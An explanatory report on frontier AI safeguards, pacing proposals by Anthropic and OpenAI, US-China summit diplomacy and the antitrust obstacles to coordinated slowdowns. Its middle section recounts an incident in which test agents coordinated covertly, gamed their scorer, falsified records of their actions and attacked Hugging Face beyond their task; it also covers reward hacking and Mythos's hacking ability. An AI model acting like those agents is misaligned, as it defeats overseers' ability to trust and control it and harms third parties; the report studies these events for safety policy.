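# AI companies, governments and summit diplomacy on safeguards for frontier models

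## What are frontier models and their safeguards, and why did national leaders take them up?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Such models write software, answer research questions and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. They became a matter for heads of state in 2026, when AI was on the agenda as US President Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May and again in Washington in September. Days before the Washington meeting, the heads of leading AI companies asked governments to help slow and check the development of their companies' most capable products.

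A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model from causing serious harm, whether in training, testing, release, security or use.

### How companies build and release a frontier model

Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. They feed it an enormous amount of text and code, adjusting the weights until it is good at predicting what comes next. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring program grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If cheating scores well, training strengthens cheating, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

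All this takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, and few companies can pay for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, where Meta and xAI also compete. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of taking a shortcut through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Beijing calls the accusation groundless, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

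Developers test a new model by giving it problems, often in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the model can run code without affecting anything outside it. They can then release the model in two main ways. They can keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them filter requests and cut off users. Or they can publish the weights, as Chinese developers often do, after which anyone with enough hardware can run the model and nobody can recall it. Companies keep some models for internal research only, and a rule that applies only at release doesn't cover those.

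### Five kinds of safeguard

Limits on the pace of development slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would take the time to make each model safe, and outside assessors would confirm that they had. He says this does not mean halting training or technical progress. In the summer of 2026, after the security incident described below, OpenAI took a similar step on its own by pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) in late August.

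Testing before release checks a model for dangerous abilities while the developer can still withhold it. The developer can run the tests alone or give outside testers access. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 while the public had no access to it.

Restrictions on access and use limit who can use a model and what it will do for them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that since October 2026 security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access, with fewer of their requests blocked. Restrictions by country are less effective. Anthropic bars users in China, but *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes a year of increasingly sophisticated workarounds by startups, researchers and enthusiasts.

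Securing a model's weights matters because anyone who copies them gets the model without the developer's filters. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model behind the July incident and tightened access to the weights of other models.

Incident reporting means telling others what went wrong in time for them to act. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within days of detecting a break-in and advised its users to replace their access credentials. The equivalent between governments would be an incident line, a channel through which the United States and China warn each other of serious AI incidents.

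### Promises, laws, statements and treaties

A safeguard can be voluntary or required by law. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment loses reputation and perhaps customers, but usually faces no legal penalty. One such commitment is Amodei's pledge to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside the company. A law binds every company under its jurisdiction and carries penalties, but it has limited force in other countries. China has regulated generative AI since 2023 (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*), but those rules do not govern how an American laboratory trains its models.

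A political statement by leaders declares a shared position without creating a legal duty. It doesn't need parliamentary approval, so leaders can agree on one quickly and their successors can drop it as quickly. In 2024 the American and Chinese governments agreed in this way that humans, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A treaty binds states under international law, normally after each has ratified it at home. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. No world police force enforces treaties, so the parties depend on verification, which means checking that the others are keeping the agreement.

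### How a summit produces results

Most of the work happens before the leaders meet. It can begin years earlier with unofficial talks between experts, which diplomats call Track II. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and MacCarthy and Schonander credit such talks with preparing the ground for a government meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

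Ministers then settle what the leaders can announce. On 20 September 2026, four days before Xi's visit to the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) described the talks as setting the stage for possible agreements on trade and AI. According to The Business Times, Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed to set up an AI dialogue. He also said the United States had proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of national security incidents, but the two sides had not yet agreed to it. A working group was to continue the talks the next day.

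The leaders' meeting can confirm what the ministers prepared, change it or leave it open. Afterwards each government usually publishes its own account, known as a readout. The two readouts may differ because each government writes for its own public and chooses what to stress. A commitment that appears in only one readout is weaker evidence of agreement than one that appears in both.

Much also depends on whom each side sends to the talks that follow. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told reporters in May that Beijing had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge of AI to talks under President Biden, and had used those talks mainly to gather information about the United States. She would judge new talks by whether technical experts attended, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*.

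### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its strong security. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos could also write programs to exploit many of the flaws, in most cases without human guidance.

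Attackers and defenders can use the same skill, so Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It offered the model through Project Glasswing to eleven named partners and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and none was Chinese.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is the best outside evidence from that spring of how dangerous the model was. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any at that level before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps against 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active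 defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

Anthropic reported in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos rated as serious in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and volunteers often maintain. They judged 90.6% of these flaws to be real, but only 62.4% to be serious. Maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

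In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic publicity move, complained that Anthropic withheld the details and that almost nothing had been patched, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He was right about the patches, although the update came only six weeks into the customary 90-day period for repairs, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The evidence leans against his claim about Mythos. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. However, this compares Mythos with only one other model, and the result was made public by Anthropic.

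Anthropic soon had competition. In February, AISI had estimated that AI hacking skills were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both performed well above that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Withholding one model therefore does little more than allow some time for repairs.

Beijing was concerned about who had access to Mythos. At an unofficial meeting in Singapore in April, a Chinese think tank representative asked Anthropic for access, and the company refused. US officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to a New York Times report summarised in Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*. Chinese officials had at first dismissed the claims about Mythos as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what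 they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford University, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes how that scepticism turned into worry that American firms could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. By August, officials in Beijing feared that the United States could use such models as an offensive weapon, according to people familiar with their thinking cited in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

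Both sides had some grounds for the fear. The US National Security Agency, which conducts much of America's electronic espionage, was already trying out Mythos in May, Axios reported. The previous November, Anthropic had accused Beijing of using its Claude model to automate part of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

A company's product decision thus reached two presidents. The Reuters journalist Laurie Chen reported on 13 May that White House officials had acknowledged before the Beijing summit that systems like Mythos made a channel of communication with China essential. Lee also attributes the momentum behind AI safety before the summit at least partly to Mythos. But two US officials told Chen that substantive commitments were unlikely.

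### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Mythos raised the question of what people might do with a frontier model. In July 2026, a group of AI agents caused damage without any human directing them to.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, chiefly an unreleased research model, on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a hidden string of data. The agents worked in sandboxes and were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to measure their ability. Some of the exercises may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves.

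Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered one another through a server that supplied them with software, and turned it into a message board. In under a week they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, and one agent handed out hundreds of tasks. Much of their effort went into finding ways to fool the program that would score them, and some learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which was not part of their assignment.

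The agents seem to have attacked to get a high score. OpenAI emphasises that agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly meant to find out how the scoring worked. Many agents already had the right answer by illegitimate means and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued, while others declined to take part.

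The investigators acknowledge limits to their work. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment. OpenAI's own account agrees with theirs on the main events, and Hugging Face had described the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible.

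The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data, some of which they copied to a public page. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

Some safeguards worked poorly during the incident. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. It later estimated that the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Restrictions on use also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face tried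 to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had published.

The incident reached the leaders less directly than Mythos had, largely through the companies. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for pacing; the other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of building their successors. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over computers across the internet. His account calls for some caution because he runs a direct competitor of OpenAI, though he writes that similar, milder incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.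 METR had documented dozens and was urging companies to log such cases and open the worst to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. When Bessent proposed his notification mechanism to the Chinese in September, both governments had a recent example of the kind of event it might have to cover.

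## What have AI companies asked governments to do?

AI company heads had asked governments for help before. In May 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined hundreds of researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no policy. Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei has since explained that nobody could yet tell what form the dangers would take, so a stricter law might have missed them. He took Mythos as proof that the dangers had arrived. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked the US government to treat frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Under his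 proposal, a qualified outsider would test every model above a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable.

The June proposal dealt mostly with finished models, but over the summer attention moved to how fast companies were building them. In August, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter calling for the means to control the pace of frontier AI development, because the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

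OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on 6 September in a post titled *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments everywhere to prioritise international coordination, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*. Mowshowitz (2026), also titled *An Alien Mind*, summarises Pachocki as expecting recursive self-improvement within a few years and saying that OpenAI will hold back by itself where necessary but cannot do the whole job alone.

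### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, twelve days before Trump and Xi met in Washington. His two reasons were the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, which he believes has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer.

Amodei had seen little value in earlier calls to slow down. In 2023, he writes, nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could have learned little from them about dangerous AI. Current models do misbehave, and researchers can study how. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*,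 companies would spend the time on alignment, testing, running their operations more carefully and interpretability, the science of working out what happens inside a model. The argument assumes that lessons from today's models will still hold for much more capable ones.

The plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order.

**Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would admit a team of outside evaluators, who would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both its models and how it trains them. Some bank regulators already place supervisors among a bank's staff. The step matters to the rest of the plan because competitors have little reason to rely on a promise to slow down if they cannot check it. It would also cover a gap in the June proposal, since an inspection just before release would have come too late for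 the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were running in OpenAI's internal tests. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require the same of other companies.

Amodei wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. He also wants companies to start on voluntary standards while legislators work, because laws take time and AI is moving quickly.

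Amodei argues that democracies can safely slow down only if they are well ahead of China, so he wants to keep their lead as large as possible, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. To preserve that lead, he supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation.

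**Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The United States and other democracies would seek whatever agreements they can with countries such as China, while taking seriously the difficulty of verification. Amodei raises the idea of a worldwide pause but calls an agreement on one unlikely. At a minimum, he wants Washington and Beijing to agree that neither will use AI to develop biological weapons, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. Both countries already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing such weapons by any method, so the pledge would add little to their legal duties. It might still be a useful first agreement because neither side would have to give up anything it says it wants.

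The chip controls make the last step harder. Although they make a slowdown look acceptable in Washington, from Beijing's perspective the same company is asking China to accept limits while asking the United States to keep China behind.

### What the other company heads supported

Altman had also appealed to the two presidents the day before the essay came out, telling Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made a deal on AI safety. He later called publicly for a coordinated slowdown and asked the US government to help arrange it, according to Forlini.

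In his reply to Amodei's essay, he agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also give evaluators access similar to that of employees. He set out what he wanted from governments in a longer post on 14 September. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as welcoming a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but he did not think companies had to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before they began. He saw international coordination as the clearest case in which OpenAI would need government help. He added that companies' earlier safety policies dealt mainly with releasing a finished model. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities substantially.

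Other endorsements were shorter. Hassabis expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing". Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly does not treat as an endorsement of the whole plan. Musk then said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is much weaker than Amodei's proposal, because a model that a company keeps to itself can still help to build the next one. An unreleased model was also the main cause of the July incident.

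### OpenAI's proposal for common standards

On 21 September OpenAI published a more technical request, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. In it, the company asked the United States to lead an effort to write international standards for frontier models, particularly on recursive self-improvement. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely.

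The company named three problems that common standards could ease: countries are writing different rules for testing and reporting, each is reluctant to act alone, and many lack the expertise to judge frontier models. For example, if one government counts an agent's unauthorised internet access as a serious incident and another doesn't count it at all, they can learn little from their incident figures about which country has the bigger problem.

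Governments would agree on how to measure AI capabilities and how far a laboratory has automated its own research. They would set rules for human oversight that trigger an immediate review when something goes wrong. They would also use the same incident severity levels and reporting thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. The standards would cover models with published weights as well as those that companies keep on their own servers.

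OpenAI also asked for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other of vulnerabilities and threats. These differ from the incident line between governments that Bessent had just proposed to the Chinese. OpenAI spoke well of the US-China dialogue, according to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026).

Under the proposal, each government would decide whether to put the standards into its own law, and the framework would not create licences, compulsory reviews before release or a duty to obtain approval. A government hostile to regulation would therefore find the proposal much easier to accept than Amodei's June plan, but the standards alone would not let anyone stop a dangerous model.

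The proposed route also has a gap, because it leaves out China, the only country besides the United States with several developers near the frontier. OpenAI wanted to build on a network of AI safety institutes that the American member, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), set up in 2024. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) lists the countries OpenAI mentioned: Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom.

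### The Security Council briefing

Two days later Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council, together with Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. The 15-member council can make decisions that bind all UN members, but the United States and China can each veto them.

Amodei, who spoke by video, made the most specific requests. He wanted states to agree not to develop biological weapons with AI, to test models by the same standards, to improve evaluation and verification, and to report serious safety incidents internationally, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He did not limit these requests to democracies. He also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each model it released safe, according to The Journal's *We will slow down as much as necessary*.

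Altman spoke more about who should make the most important decisions. He told the UN Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make them alone and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them. He said countries that compete and dislike each other have sometimes cooperated when faced with a powerful new technology. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that he said this had to be one of those times.

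Delangue, by contrast, argued that attacks would increasingly come from closed systems, while defenders would rely on open tools that organisations around the world could afford, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). During the July attack, his company had to fall back on an open Chinese model, but it also makes money from hosting open models. His argument is a problem for any plan to have governments block dangerous releases, because a cautious regulator would probably restrict open models first.

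### The five principles of November

By late November, Amodei was asking mainly for American legislation and putting less emphasis on diplomacy with China than he had before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI.

Four of the principles develop his earlier proposals:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model when it starts training it and again when it starts using it internally. It would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
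- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block the training and internal use of a model as well as its release, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **Pacing.** The government would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

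The fifth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Amodei points out that self-improvement comes in degrees. AI companies have for years used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters training data. In full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without human intervention or understanding. A law has to draw a line somewhere between the two, and it is hard to say which research tasks a model should be allowed to do.

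Amodei's solution is a rule requiring companies to wait before using a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably. Under his proposal, a company could meanwhile use the new model for safety research and continue capability research with its older models.

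A fixed wait acts as a speed limit because it restricts researchers only mildly when progress is slow and more as progress speeds up. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every *d* days and the wait is *w* days. The best model that researchers may use for capability work then has 2^(−*w*/*d*) times the ability of the best model they possess. With a 60-day wait, that is about 71% if ability doubles every 120 days and 25% if it doubles every 30 days.

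The effect may still be modest. Lifland's group modelled a 60-to-90-day wait beginning in January 2027 and found that, in the model, it delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could try to get around such a rule by improving its models in many steps, none significant by itself. Much of the rule's effect would depend on how the law measured differences in capabilities and on whether inspectors could tell capability research from safety research.

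Anthropic is trying a weaker version on itself. It has set a 14-day waiting period and put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In Lifland's model, keeping up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress delays the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate slightly understates the effect.

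Lifland supports much of the plan but considers it far too weak. He would rather cap the compute that companies may spend on AI research. He also thinks that making very capable AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic law cannot be enough. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as it can to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown for both countries. If the talks failed, it should resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei still rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get there first. Much of their disagreement is about how long the safety work will take, since an American lead might cover a year or two but ten years would require an agreement with China.

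In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that a law could describe them well enough to stop an unwilling company from producing an empty one. He also agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Amodei also asked Congress to pass three bills aimed at restraining China: the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts.

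### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They asked for shared standards that would limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. At each of a series of capability thresholds, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before continuing. They said the main criterion for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the models.

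OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, used together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came next at position *i*, then over a text of *N* words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5, so lower is better. (Models really predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

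Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, which makes it convenient for setting thresholds. But to compare companies, regulators would have to test their models on the same unpublished text and correct for differences in how the models divide words. Perplexity also mainly reflects the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking or research without improving its perplexity, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss the kind of progress that worries Pachocki and Amodei most.

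### Who asks for what

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved closer since September, but they still want different things from governments.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous model | A legal power for government, covering training and internal use as well as release | No licences or approvals in the September standards; since November, proof of safeguards at each capability threshold |
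| Outside evaluators | Compulsory for all frontier companies | Adopts them voluntarily; welcomes consistent federal requirements |
| Recursive self-improvement | A waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Common measurements and rules for human oversight |
| Other countries | A ban on AI-made biological weapons, incident reporting, and strict chip controls on China | A coordinated slowdown and technical standards, led by the United States |

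In September, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI endorsed the general idea of pacing but did not propose a comparable plan. Google has since joined OpenAI and Anthropic in planning their own standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Meta was not among the early supporters. When OpenAI described its training pause in August, the trade publication PYMNTS ran the story under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

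Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that frontier companies use, did not join the call either. Shortly after Amodei's first essay, Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was speaking on stage. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress. This is evidence of Trump's opinion more than of Huang's, but Nvidia has obvious reasons to stay out, since slower development could mean fewer chip orders and Amodei wants to close the Chinese market to its best products.

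DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai do not appear to have publicly supported or opposed the proposals. The Chinese replies came from the foreign ministry and the state press. It is therefore unclear whether any of China's leading developers would accept embedded evaluators or a waiting period, even if Beijing allowed it.

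## Why do companies ask for limits they could adopt alone?

Treasury Secretary Bessent said on CNBC on 21 September that the companies "can slow down any time they want to," according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). Others in Washington had responded similarly to Amodei's first essay. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies had a corporate responsibility to make their products safe. According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), David Sacks, who built the administration's hands-off approach to AI, told them to go ahead and stop pretending they needed permission.

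Bessent was right that a company can slow down by itself, and OpenAI had already done so that summer. The companies' main answer is that the others might carry on. Anthropic's research institute wrote in June that a pause by one company would change who was in front but achieve little else. OpenAI also appealed to legitimacy, saying in its June report that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

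### The race as a game

The lawyer Nicholas Felstead calls the race a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each participant expects to do better by defecting. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) takes the idea from earlier work by Amanda Askell and others. A game with two companies illustrates the problem. The payoffs are invented, and a higher number is better for the company.

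| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A expects B to pace, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. A therefore gets 1 more by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking its promise.

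Suppose that an inspector catches a racing company with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *P*, measured in the same units as the payoffs. A racing company then gets 4 − *qP* against a rival that paces and 2 − *qP* against a rival that races. Pacing is the better choice in both cases when *qP* is greater than 1, which requires a penalty above 2 if the inspector has a 50% chance of catching a racer and above 10 if the chance is 10%. In these terms, the companies are asking the government to raise *q* and *P* for everybody.

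A good reputation can have the same effect as a penalty. If pacing brings a company goodwill worth more than 1 from customers and recruits, it will pace even against a rival that races. Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy relies on this effect. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has similarly argued that companies will fix their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. But customers can't refuse to buy a model that a company uses only for internal research, and Amodei himself says the commercial race to the bottom is very real.

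Real companies also face this choice more than once, so a company may pace now because it fears that its rival will otherwise race in every later round. Suppose each company values the next round at a fraction *δ* of the present one. Pacing forever is then worth 3/(1 − *δ*), while racing now and facing a racing rival ever after is worth 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Pacing is worth more if *δ* is above one half, a condition that companies expecting to be in business for years should easily meet. Recursive self-improvement could change this if one round of racing gave a company a permanent lead, because its rival would have no later chance to retaliate.

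Cooperation is harder with more companies because the careful ones have to worry about the least careful. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

The payoffs also leave out everyone who doesn't own or run an AI company. If racing endangers the public, the case for intervening is stronger than the companies' own preferences suggest. But customers may lose when both companies pace, as they do when a cartel restricts supply. Two oil producers face the same payoffs. Both earn more if they agree to pump less, but each is tempted to cheat, so they too would welcome an outsider who punished cheating. The game therefore explains why companies might ask governments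 for limits, but it fits a desire for safety and a desire for less competition equally well.

### What rivals may agree on

Competition law exists largely to break up such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", so courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint decision to stop developing products looks a lot like one.

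Courts may not accept safety as an excuse even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban protected the public from dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead adds that a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not.

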